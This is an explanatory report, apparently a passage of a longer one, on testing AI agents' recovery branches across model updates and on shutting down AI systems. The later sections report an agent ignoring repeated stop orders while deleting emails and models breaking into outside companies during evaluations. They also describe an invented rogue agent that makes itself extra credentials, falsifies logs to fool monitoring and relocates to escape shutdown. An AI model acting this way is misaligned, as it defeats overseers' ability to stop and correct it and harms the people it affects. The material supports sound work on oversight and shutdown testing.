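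Notes that are always in the prompt can distract an agent when nothing is wrong. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that deleting lessons about failures from an agent's permanent notes raised its average score in a simulated online shop from 0.335 to 0.391. The warning in ToolMaze may not have had this effect, since the researchers used it only in runs that contained a fault.

Sentry keeps its lessons outside the agent's prompt and works as follows:

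1. A monitor examines the agent's latest action and its last five steps.
2. If the agent is stuck in a loop, or its reasoning does not fit what it has observed, the monitor names the type of failure.
3. It finds up to five lessons about similar failures and shows them to the agent.
4. It watches the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

Ji and colleagues took 200 moments at which Sentry had stepped in and continued the run from each one twice, once with its help and once without. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. The final score was better with help in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. The monitor itself classified whether the agent had recovered, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with it 82% of the time. Sentry's main weakness for a rarely used branch is that it learns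 from failures it has already encountered, so it may have no relevant lesson the first time the branch is needed.

Fixed code outside the model can be more effective when engineers know exactly which fault to expect. In an earlier AgentFaultBench experiment, one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's full successes after rate limits from 21 to 46 out of 48. A server can also give each request an identifying number and ignore any request whose number it has already processed. In UndoBench, the two commercial models recovered from lost confirmations 33% of the time when 3 of the 12 tasks had this protection, and 97% of the time, with no duplicate changes, when all 12 had it.

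Fixed code, like any contingency path with a narrow trigger, does not run when a failure falls outside that trigger. In the GitLab test, a false verification message produced no error, so the automatic retry never started, and GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in only 3 of 24 runs. With the neutral message, it met them in 23 runs, because a separate check had detected that the verification was missing.

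### The restore branch when an agent runs it

Most examples of database migration that an agent has learned from probably end with matching row counts and a working website. Those examples don't show how to restore the database when a migration fails.

A lost confirmation is especially dangerous here. Suppose the agent restores the snapshot, the website reopens, and customers place 50 orders before the agent's connection times out. If the agent concludes that the restore failed and runs it again, it erases those orders. UndoBench lists faults during a rollback, such as a restore that breaks halfway, as a separate category but does not test them.

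The company can remove much of this risk without relying on the agent's judgement. Ordinary code should compare the row counts and give each restore an ID so that the server won't run the same one twice. The code should also block the restore if orders have arrived since the snapshot, in case the agent assumes nothing has changed. The agent's account should not have permission to delete the snapshot. Keeping the old server as a failover would reduce the damage from most other mistakes. In Ross and colleagues' terms, these measures reduce *u*.

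That leaves the agent to work out what has gone wrong, choose between waiting and stopping, and tell the staff. Engineers can test these decisions on a copy of the database by injecting one fault at a time:

| Fault | Right response | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The server asks for a five-second wait | Wait, then continue | Reporting that the restore is impossible |
| The restore finishes but the confirmation is lost | Check the database before doing anything else | Restoring again |
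| The restore stops halfway | Keep the website closed and call the staff | Reopening the website with incomplete data |
| The agent has no permission to read the snapshot | Stop and call the staff | Repeated attempts, or a false report of success |
| The counts match but the phone numbers are garbled | Leave the website on the old server and call the staff | Trusting the counts |

Each fault needs many runs with different wording and timing. Some runs should contain no fault, to show whether the recovery instructions make the agent stop or restore unnecessarily. The engineers should also compare those instructions with a neutral message, as Gupta did, before assuming the instructions help.

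After each run, an engineer who knows the procedure can review the situations the agent reached and write down what it should have done, which is the central step of DAgger. A company that cannot retrain the model can use these corrections to improve the code and the instructions. It can also keep the cases to test the next version, because an update may break a response that used to be right.

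## Keeping an approved branch valid when the model changes

An agent carrying out an approved plan can start to behave differently even if nobody edits the plan, because its actions also depend on the model, the prompt, the tools and the system that serves the model, any of which can change. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists "instability under change" as one of six risks of putting language models into products such as clinical research software. A new model version or an edited prompt can change the product's behaviour even when its code stays the same, and the product may then need a fresh assessment.

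Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. None of them was a new model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
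- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed this four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The bug in the second change was a latent defect. It got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A database migration could easily leave a session idle. If the agent waited two hours for the data to load, part of its reasoning would be missing when it had to decide whether to restore.

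### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. An update can raise the average score and still cause many of them.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, because the June version called almost every number composite and half of the test numbers were prime. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around the code, and with these removed, 70% of its programs passed. The newer model therefore wrote better code but would have broken software that ran its output directly. On a medical exam, accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of the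 answers changed.

More recent models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports tests in which successive models used the same prompts to grade how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of two data sets. Across both sets, 28.0% of the judgements went from right to wrong. (The paper calls this a share of the older model's correct judgements, but that would be too few to explain the fall.) With a different prompt, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%, so a company can't infer the effect on its own prompt from other people's results. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was much less disruptive, with only 2.3% of judgements under the first prompt going from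 right to wrong.

An approved branch is a standing rule. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rules still hold when the model changes. The study gave three open models the same role, principles and record of past decisions, then put each under pressure to break workplace rules in 12 regulated fields. Gemma4-31B complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Repeat runs of the same model differed by at most 0.8 points, so the gap between Gemma and GLM is probably real. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.3 points.

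Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues also asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model promised strong compliance in every run, so asking a new model whether it will follow the approved plan is almost useless as a test. Telling the agent that its values had not changed with the update also made no significant difference. The scenarios were multiple-choice and the models came from different developers, so the figures don't show how much an agent's behavior would change between two versions of one model.

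### Predicting which cases will regress

If engineers could predict the negative flips, they could send those cases to a person or to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a warning signal in six updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were tested on two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

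Flips were common even where scores rose. Mistral 0.3 scored 1.8 points higher than version 0.2 on the MATH benchmark, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved. On an easier mathematics benchmark, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models scored about 28% to 33% on one set where guessing alone would give 25%.

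Sheng and Lu tested these signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Confidence | How probable the model considers its own answer |
| Logit margin | The gap between its two highest-scoring options |
| Attention entropy | How widely its attention is spread over the input |
| Output divergence | How far the two versions differ in the probabilities they give the options |
| Likelihood drift | How much more probable one version considers a given answer than the other does |
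| Token divergence | How far their predictions of each next word (or part of one) differ |
| Representation drift | How far their internal activity differs on the same text |

Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on one multiple-choice benchmark. On harder mathematics and programming, likelihood drift and token divergence more often added useful information, but how much they helped depended on the update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

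Those scores cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and in live use a company would not know which questions these were. Over all questions, the scores of 0.82 to 0.85 fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three of the cases. With the better signal in each case, this repaired 29% to 40% of the flips, but total accuracy clearly improved in only one case, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have handled. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company would probably do worse.

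The study did not cover large models or models that reason before answering, and providers of closed models do not expose most of these signals. For now, engineers can't rely on a warning signal to detect whether an update has broken a branch, so they have to trigger the branch and see what the agent does.

### A function that passed one day and failed the next

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried this kind of testing by hand. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary website and ran each prompt three to five times. Some changes between models would have broken other software. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested.

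One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. This is possible, and they cite an Anthropic report on serving bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. But chance could also explain a single case. If Sonnet 4 makes the encoding mistake in one answer out of five, there is about a 25% chance of getting three clean answers one day and at least one bad answer among three the next. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a single day's tests are unreliable than that Anthropic made a hidden update.

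Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, code that uses a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, and all structured output must be valid. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and had no way to measure how much of the important behaviour their prompts covered.

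### Why averages hide a broken branch

Suppose a regression suite has 1,000 cases, and five of them exercise the restore branch. After an update, the agent handles the branch correctly 60% of the time, down from 99%. On average, about two more cases fail (5 × 0.39), which lowers the total score by about 0.2 points. If each of the other 995 cases passes 95% of the time, chance alone typically moves the total by about 0.7 points. There is also an 8% chance (0.6^5) that all five branch cases pass, and then even checking them separately won't reveal the problem.

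*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single failed case is too little evidence about a system whose output varies, while the score for a whole suite is too general to show what has changed. It divides the suite into "slices" of related cases and looks for a drop in any slice's score. The tool forms the slices from an agent's logs and ranks them by how likely it is that a change has harmed them. On software-repair tasks, it did better than testing the slices in random order. However, it groups cases by how the agent behaves, so the cases for one branch might end up in several slices. It is simpler to put all the cases for an approved branch in their own slice.

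Drift statistics can hide a broken branch in the same way. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

D = P(*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*))

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, declining, asking a person or authorising an action. If a share *q* of requests contains the trigger, D splits into two parts:

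D = *q* × D_trigger + (1 − *q*) × D_ordinary

Suppose the trigger occurs once in 100,000 requests and the update changes 2% of ordinary outcomes. D is 2.000% if the new version handles the trigger exactly as before, and 2.001% if it handles every trigger differently. A sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of containing the trigger.

The company should therefore measure D_trigger separately, on cases that all contain the trigger. It also needs to know how much outcomes vary when the model has not been updated. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between versions, and 2.8% to 7.0% changed when they ran the same version twice. D_trigger also misses some changes, as Abbas and colleagues recognise. If both versions choose to restore but the new one picks the wrong snapshot, the type of outcome is the same and D_trigger is zero.

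### A test quota for each branch

The most direct remedy is to give every approved branch its own tests and its own pass mark. Suppose the company runs 100 varied cases of the restore branch after each update, and blocks the update if four or more fail:

| True success rate on the branch | Chance that the company blocks the update |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% |

A fall to 60% would almost never go undetected. But this quota is too small to show that the branch fails less than once in 1,000 demands. That would take thousands of trials.

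The quota must also include cases where the branch should not run. If the new version wrongly starts a restore in 1 ordinary request out of 10,000, and the real trigger occurs once in 100,000, it will run about ten unnecessary restores for every necessary one. An unnecessary restore and a missed one may differ greatly in the harm they do. Abbas and colleagues recommend sorting tests by the harm a failure would cause as well as by how often the situation arises.

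Frequent model updates make all this a lot of work. Google released four Gemini Flash models, 3.5 through 3.8, between May and September 2026. A company with 20 approved branches that adopted all four would have had to run 8,000 cases, plus those in which the branch should stay idle. Software can run the cases so that people examine only the outcomes that changed. The company can also make fewer branches depend on the model, since a model update can't alter steps that run in ordinary code.

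### Pinned versions and their retirement dates

A company can avoid many unplanned updates by pinning its agent to one dated version of a model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for industrial control, along with recording the model's identifier with every decision and replaying past faults after each update. It suggests judging a replay by whether a separate validator accepts the agent's action, because two differently worded answers may be equally safe.

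When another company runs the model, pinning a version only postpones the change. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later. The customer who started the thread could not tell whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version shut down, or which model it would then refer to. Software that switches to the general name automatically may run the branch on a model it was never tested with.

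OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows six months' notice before retirement for a group of audio models, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* specifies at least 60 days for publicly released models. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail with an error, so retirement can create a latent defect in a branch that calls its own model. A branch that runs four times a year on average has about a 52% chance of not running in any 60 days. If nobody reads the notice, the company may discover the retirement in the middle of a failed migration. A daily test request to the pinned model would reveal it sooner. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the version as long as it likes.

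A pinned model may also behave differently if the provider changes something else. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator in an experiment. The main effect was strong in May 2026 but zero in all eight runs in June, which the paper attributes to a silent update. This is weak evidence, because nobody observed an update and a fault in the experiment could also have produced eight zeros. Pinning the model would not have protected Claude Code's users from the three changes of spring 2026, although Anthropic says that customers who used the model directly through its API were unaffected.

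### Running the old and new versions side by side

Before it switches versions, the company can give both the same work and compare them. Kang and colleagues' method of repeating the original model's runs carries over well:

1. Run the old version on a set of cases.
2. Run the old version again in a fresh session, to see how much its behaviour varies by chance.
3. Run the new version on the same cases with the same prompt and tools.
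4. Look for differences larger than those between the first two runs, separately for each branch.

Engineers can use live requests to find unnecessary restores, because ordinary requests are plentiful, but real triggers are rare. At 1,000 requests a day, a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 requests will appear about every 100 days, so engineers have to inject it or replay old incidents.

Only one version can be allowed to act on the live database. If the new version would have chosen a different step, everything after that step reflects the old version's choice. For a task with many steps, each version therefore needs its own copy of the database, and running both roughly doubles the computing required.

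### Testing the rollback

Going back to the old model is also a contingency path, and it can fail when the company needs it. The provider may have retired the old model. The new model may have saved notes in a form that the old one misreads, or engineers may have rewritten the prompt to suit the new one. Going back also does not undo the new model's changes to the database.

A rollback can also lose correct behaviour. When Yu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. Switching back to Llama 3 turned 21.8% from right to wrong, because the newer model was considerably more accurate. If the company has approved any branches since the update, it has to test them on the old version before it relies on a rollback.

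A realistic test would start a migration on the new version, let the model write its notes, then switch to the old version halfway through and trigger the restore branch. Engineers should restore the old prompt, tools and settings along with the model, because they originally tested that combination. They also need to decide in advance what result would make them go back to the old version. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the change in reasoning effort, partly because the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

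### What an approval could record

An approval that is only a signature beside a sentence doesn't show what people tested or assumed. The record below draws on the practices above and the failures described earlier. No standard prescribes it, and the entries for the database migration are invented.

| Field | Entry for the restore branch |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Code finds different row counts on the two servers after loading. Garbled data with equal counts does not start this branch. |
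| Action | Keep the website closed, restore the named snapshot once, check the result and call the engineer on duty. |
| Assumptions | The website takes no orders between the snapshot and the end of the restore. The snapshot is on separate storage, and the agent cannot delete it. The restore password is valid. |
| Tested version | The dated model identifier, reasoning effort, prompt, tools, restore script and database version. |
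| Evidence | On 11 January, 1 failure in 100 cases with the trigger and none in 100 without it. A full restore and a rollback to the previous model both worked on a copy. |
| Expiry | 11 April, or 30 days before the model's retirement date if that is sooner. |
| Events that force re-approval | A change to anything listed under "Tested version", a change in when the website takes orders, a failed drill, or any real use of the branch. |
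| If the approval has lapsed | The agent may stop and call the engineer, but may not restore. |

The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices, such as an unannounced update by the provider. Three months is a judgement call, and a company that changes its systems every day might choose a shorter period.

Software can enforce part of the record by comparing the running model, prompt and script with the tested versions before a restore, and stopping the restore if any differs. Like the check for orders placed since the snapshot, this check needs its own tests, because a faulty check could block a restore that the company urgently needs.

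*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new version of the model, the company immediately suspends the affected agent until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. This prevents an untested model from acting, but suspending an agent halfway through a migration could leave the database half converted. The last row of the table is a compromise, since the agent can still stop safely and ask for help. It works only if an engineer who has practised the restore is available to take over.

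Software is less likely to detect a change in the business. The sales manager who decides to take orders overnight may never have heard of the restore branch. The record should therefore name a person responsible for each assumption, and the manager has to consult that person before changing the website's hours.

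## Testing the shutdown of AI systems

Under the approval record for the restore branch, an agent whose approval has lapsed may only stop and call the engineer. That protects the database only if the agent obeys. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her agent delete her emails in bulk. According to Fortune (2026), the agent kept going after she told it several times to stop, so she had to stop it another way.

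An emergency shutdown therefore has to work without the AI system's cooperation. This can be simple for a system on one company's servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but he considers a worldwide one almost impossible (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

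### The parts of a shutdown

A shutdown is a contingency path with five parts:

1. Detection: someone notices that the system is doing harm.
2. Decision: a person with authority judges that the harm justifies a shutdown.
3. Order: the decision reaches whoever controls the machines.
4. Cut-off: that person stops the software, the network connection or the power.
5. Confirmation: someone checks that no copy is still running.

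Engineers can test these parts separately, as they do with a sensor, a safety computer and a valve. Some tests are safe in live service, others need a copy of the system, and a few questions only an exercise can answer:

| Part | In live service | On a copy | Only in an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Add signs of an invented incident to the logs | Let a test agent break a rule and see whether the monitor notices | Whether staff believe an alarm at 3 a.m. |
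| Decision | Review how staff suspended individual accounts | Replay the records of a past incident | Whether managers will stop a profitable service on uncertain evidence |
| Order | Send a test message to every contact at night | Send the shutdown command to test servers | Whether companies and officials can reach each other when normal channels are down |
| Cut-off | Stop a few servers or one region | Stop every server | Whether staff can cut all power to a site |
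| Confirmation | Compare the list of stopped servers with power and network readings | Hide a running copy and see whether staff find it | Whether several companies can agree that nothing is left running |

The harm continues if any of the first four parts fails. Suppose staff detect 80% of dangerous incidents in time, decide to act in 90% of those, and get the order to the right people in 95% of the cases where they decide to act. Even a perfect cut-off would then stop only 68% of incidents (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95).

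Confirming that every copy has stopped is easy to neglect because it is the last step of a shutdown. If testers hide ten running copies and staff find all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hidden copies that staff would miss is still 26%.

### Detection and decision

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies and, in some cases, went undetected for months. If detection takes 60 days, switching off the servers in a minute instead of an hour shortens the incident by less than 0.1%.

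In 2025, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* described detection of these incidents as dependent on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Experts disagreed on the best warning signs, and the industry's safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating an incident.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing "indications and warning", a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the signs that would precede an event and then watch for them. Testers could also use such a list by planting each sign and timing the response, but it would not help with signs that nobody had thought to list.

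Companies can also make part of the decision in advance. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A policy might let the engineer on duty suspend any agent that uses a password nobody gave it. The company then has to choose how many false alarms it will accept. If a monitor checks 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, it raises ten false alarms daily. Suspending ten sessions a day would be a nuisance, but shutting down the whole service that often would be intolerable.

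The narrow action can therefore have a much lower threshold than the full shutdown. Staff will also use the narrow action often enough to expose its defects. Full shutdowns will remain rare, so they need deliberate tests.

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if it were easy to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. Exercises can hide this reluctance, since ordering an imaginary shutdown has no such consequences. Smaller real decisions may be better evidence of a company's willingness to shut a system down, such as how long it took to suspend a large customer's misbehaving agent.

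### Choosing where to cut

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, classifies shutdown methods by level, owner and action. The level is the layer of technology where the shutdown happens, from chips and power supplies to software and network connections. The owner is whoever has technical control of that layer, and may not be the AI's developer. The action can be narrow or broad. For example, an owner at the network level can block one internet address or disconnect many, and an owner at the infrastructure level can shut down anything from a single chip to an entire data centre.

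If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or restrict an account. But if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to make broad cuts, causing more disruption to everyone else. Before issuing an order, officials have to work out where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, whom to contact, and how to verify the result.

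Each of these actions needs its own test. Cloudflare's engineers had used their kill switch several times before they applied it to a new type of firewall rule and caused an outage. The list of owners also needs regular checks, because people change jobs and phone numbers.

A simple test can still find some serious defects. Rep. Lieu's office describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside companies during security evaluations. A vendor had left the models with internet access they should not have had. Someone who tried to open a website from inside the test environment would probably have discovered this access. The same test might have missed the defect at OpenAI, whose models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

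### Brown University's six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses as a ladder that ends with cutting the electricity. The first three columns below summarise the ladder, and the last suggests a test for each rung.

| Action | Who acts | Why it might fail | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Plant warning signs and time the response |
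| 2. Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about | Let a test agent create extra accounts on a copy, then see whether staff find them all |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control | Ask which known copies the command would not reach |
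| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Call the operator at night without warning |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and site owners | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both | Trace every connection to one site and contact its owner |
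| 6. Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Rehearse switching off the backup power as well |

The sixth rung, disconnecting a data centre from the grid, is unusual because it is defeated by another contingency path, the backup power that data centres have to survive the loss of the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. The better the operator maintains the generators, the less a disconnection achieves. Officials would need the operator's help to switch off the backup supply, so if the fourth rung has failed because the operator refuses, the sixth may fail for the same reason.

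The legal authority to shut down an AI system is harder to test than a generator. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut power to an escaped system quickly. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order. Government lawyers can draft the papers in advance and practise finding a judge at night, which would expose missing documents and unclear responsibilities. A rehearsal can't establish whether a judge would grant the order.

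The white paper illustrates these problems with an invented incident:

- A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The developer has no control over the resulting agent.
- Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of its access.
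- It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Even if the developer's own shutdown command had passed every test, the developer could still have been unable to stop this agent. A useful test would have started with the licensed copies and determined who could stop each one.

Colgan and colleagues also explain why the rungs may fail together. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that would carry it out, or falsify the monitoring. Suppose rungs 2 to 5 each fail in 1 incident out of 10. If they failed independently, all four would fail in 1 incident out of 10,000. But if the system disables all four in 1 incident out of 100, they fail together at least that often, however well each rung performed in its own test.

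The ladder assumes that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could move to many smaller, less visible sites.

### A signal that has to keep arriving

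A shutdown command can fail silently if a wire breaks or a program ignores it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip instead require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. A broken connection would then cause a spurious trip, which people notice, instead of a latent defect.

The drawback is frequent spurious trips. If 1 message in 100,000 goes missing, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose one a minute on average. Engineers could require three missed messages in a row, which would almost eliminate stops caused by random losses but delay a real shutdown by two minutes. A fault in the central sender could still stop every chip at once.

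This design also has its own latent defect, a chip that keeps running without the signal. Engineers could look for it in live service by withholding the signal from a few chips at a time. If 300 chips chosen at random all stopped, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of defective chips at about 1%. In a data centre of 100,000 chips, as many as 1,000 could still keep running, which might be enough to run a dangerous system.

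### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and on 12 November Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal.

The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The mid-sized firm in Brown's example would probably fall below that limit, although it would be the only company that controls the agent's software.

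The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system concealing its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the Secretary would then verify through an audit, an inspection or technical data. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

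This covers the order, the cut-off and the confirmation. However, the bill does not specify periodic tests, so the first audit of a company's switch could come after the first emergency. The Secretary could recommend tests in the standards that the bill requires, but those standards are voluntary.

Two other provisions affect the incentive to test:

- A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. As drafted, this might excuse a company that never tested its switch and discovered the defect during an emergency.
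- Events during structured testing don't count as covered incidents. A company that found its system resisting shutdown in a test would not have to report it under this bill. That makes testing less risky for the company but could prevent regulators from learning about a serious weakness.

A short amendment could address the first problem by limiting the 30-day allowance to companies that had tested the switch recently.

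### California's recommendations

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to study several changes to AI law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. The proposal revived an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

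The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies should develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, a reprinted CalMatters report, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The state's power would apply when a company refused to act.

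A company could satisfy the words "verified" and "demonstrate" with one successful test, which would soon be out of date. The recommendations also call for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If legislators included the shutdown procedure in that requirement, they would come closer to the September order's idea of continuing verification. They would still have to specify what counts as a test, since stopping one server is very different from stopping every copy.

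The tester's independence also matters. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The recommendations suggest that officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the organisations that would do the verification.

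### Testing a full shutdown without stopping everyone's work

A full test would interrupt services that people depend on, possibly including hospitals and utilities. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider this risk. One alternative it lists is moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That fallback needs its own tests. An older model may give worse answers, and the backup may not have enough capacity when every customer switches at once.

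Developers can avoid much of the disruption by testing the shutdown before they release a model or when they retire it. Before release, they can shut down every copy without affecting customers. At retirement, they have to switch off every copy anyway, and could use the emergency procedure to do it. Any copy that still answered requests would reveal a gap in the procedure. A retirement is easier than an emergency, since customers have had months to leave and the staff are prepared, but it is a real shutdown across the whole service.

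Between those dates, engineers can stop one region at a time while the others take its traffic, as Netflix does in its monthly exercise. This won't show what happens when all regions stop together. For example, if the engineers use an AI agent to run commands and summarise alarms, and that agent depends on the model they are shutting down, they could lose the tool they need to confirm the shutdown as soon as it succeeds. A full shutdown of a copy of the system might reveal this problem, provided the copy includes the engineers' own tools.

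Automatic recovery can also undo a shutdown. Many services restart any program that stops and move its work to another server. If engineers stop ten copies of a model without disabling this feature, ten new ones may appear elsewhere. A test should therefore keep checking for new copies for a while after the last one has stopped.

### Exercises between organisations

An AI company can't rehearse the later stages of a shutdown alone. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the harder problem is knowing what evidence should trigger a shutdown, who has the authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

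Organisers could model a shutdown test on Google's disaster exercises and Cloudflare's drill of emergency access. They could give the developer, the cloud provider, the data centre and state officials different pieces of information from Brown's example, some of them false. They could also bar the most experienced person from helping and block the usual messaging service. Participants would have to find the agent, agree on an action and contact the right owner, who would stop a harmless test program instead of the live system. Organisers would record how long each step took and whether anyone checked for surviving copies.

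Some exercises should involve a false order. If anyone who sounds official can persuade an operator to disconnect a data centre, an attacker can use the shutdown procedure to do harm, but too many checks delay a genuine order. Repeating the exercises also keeps people in practice.

### A system that behaves differently in a test

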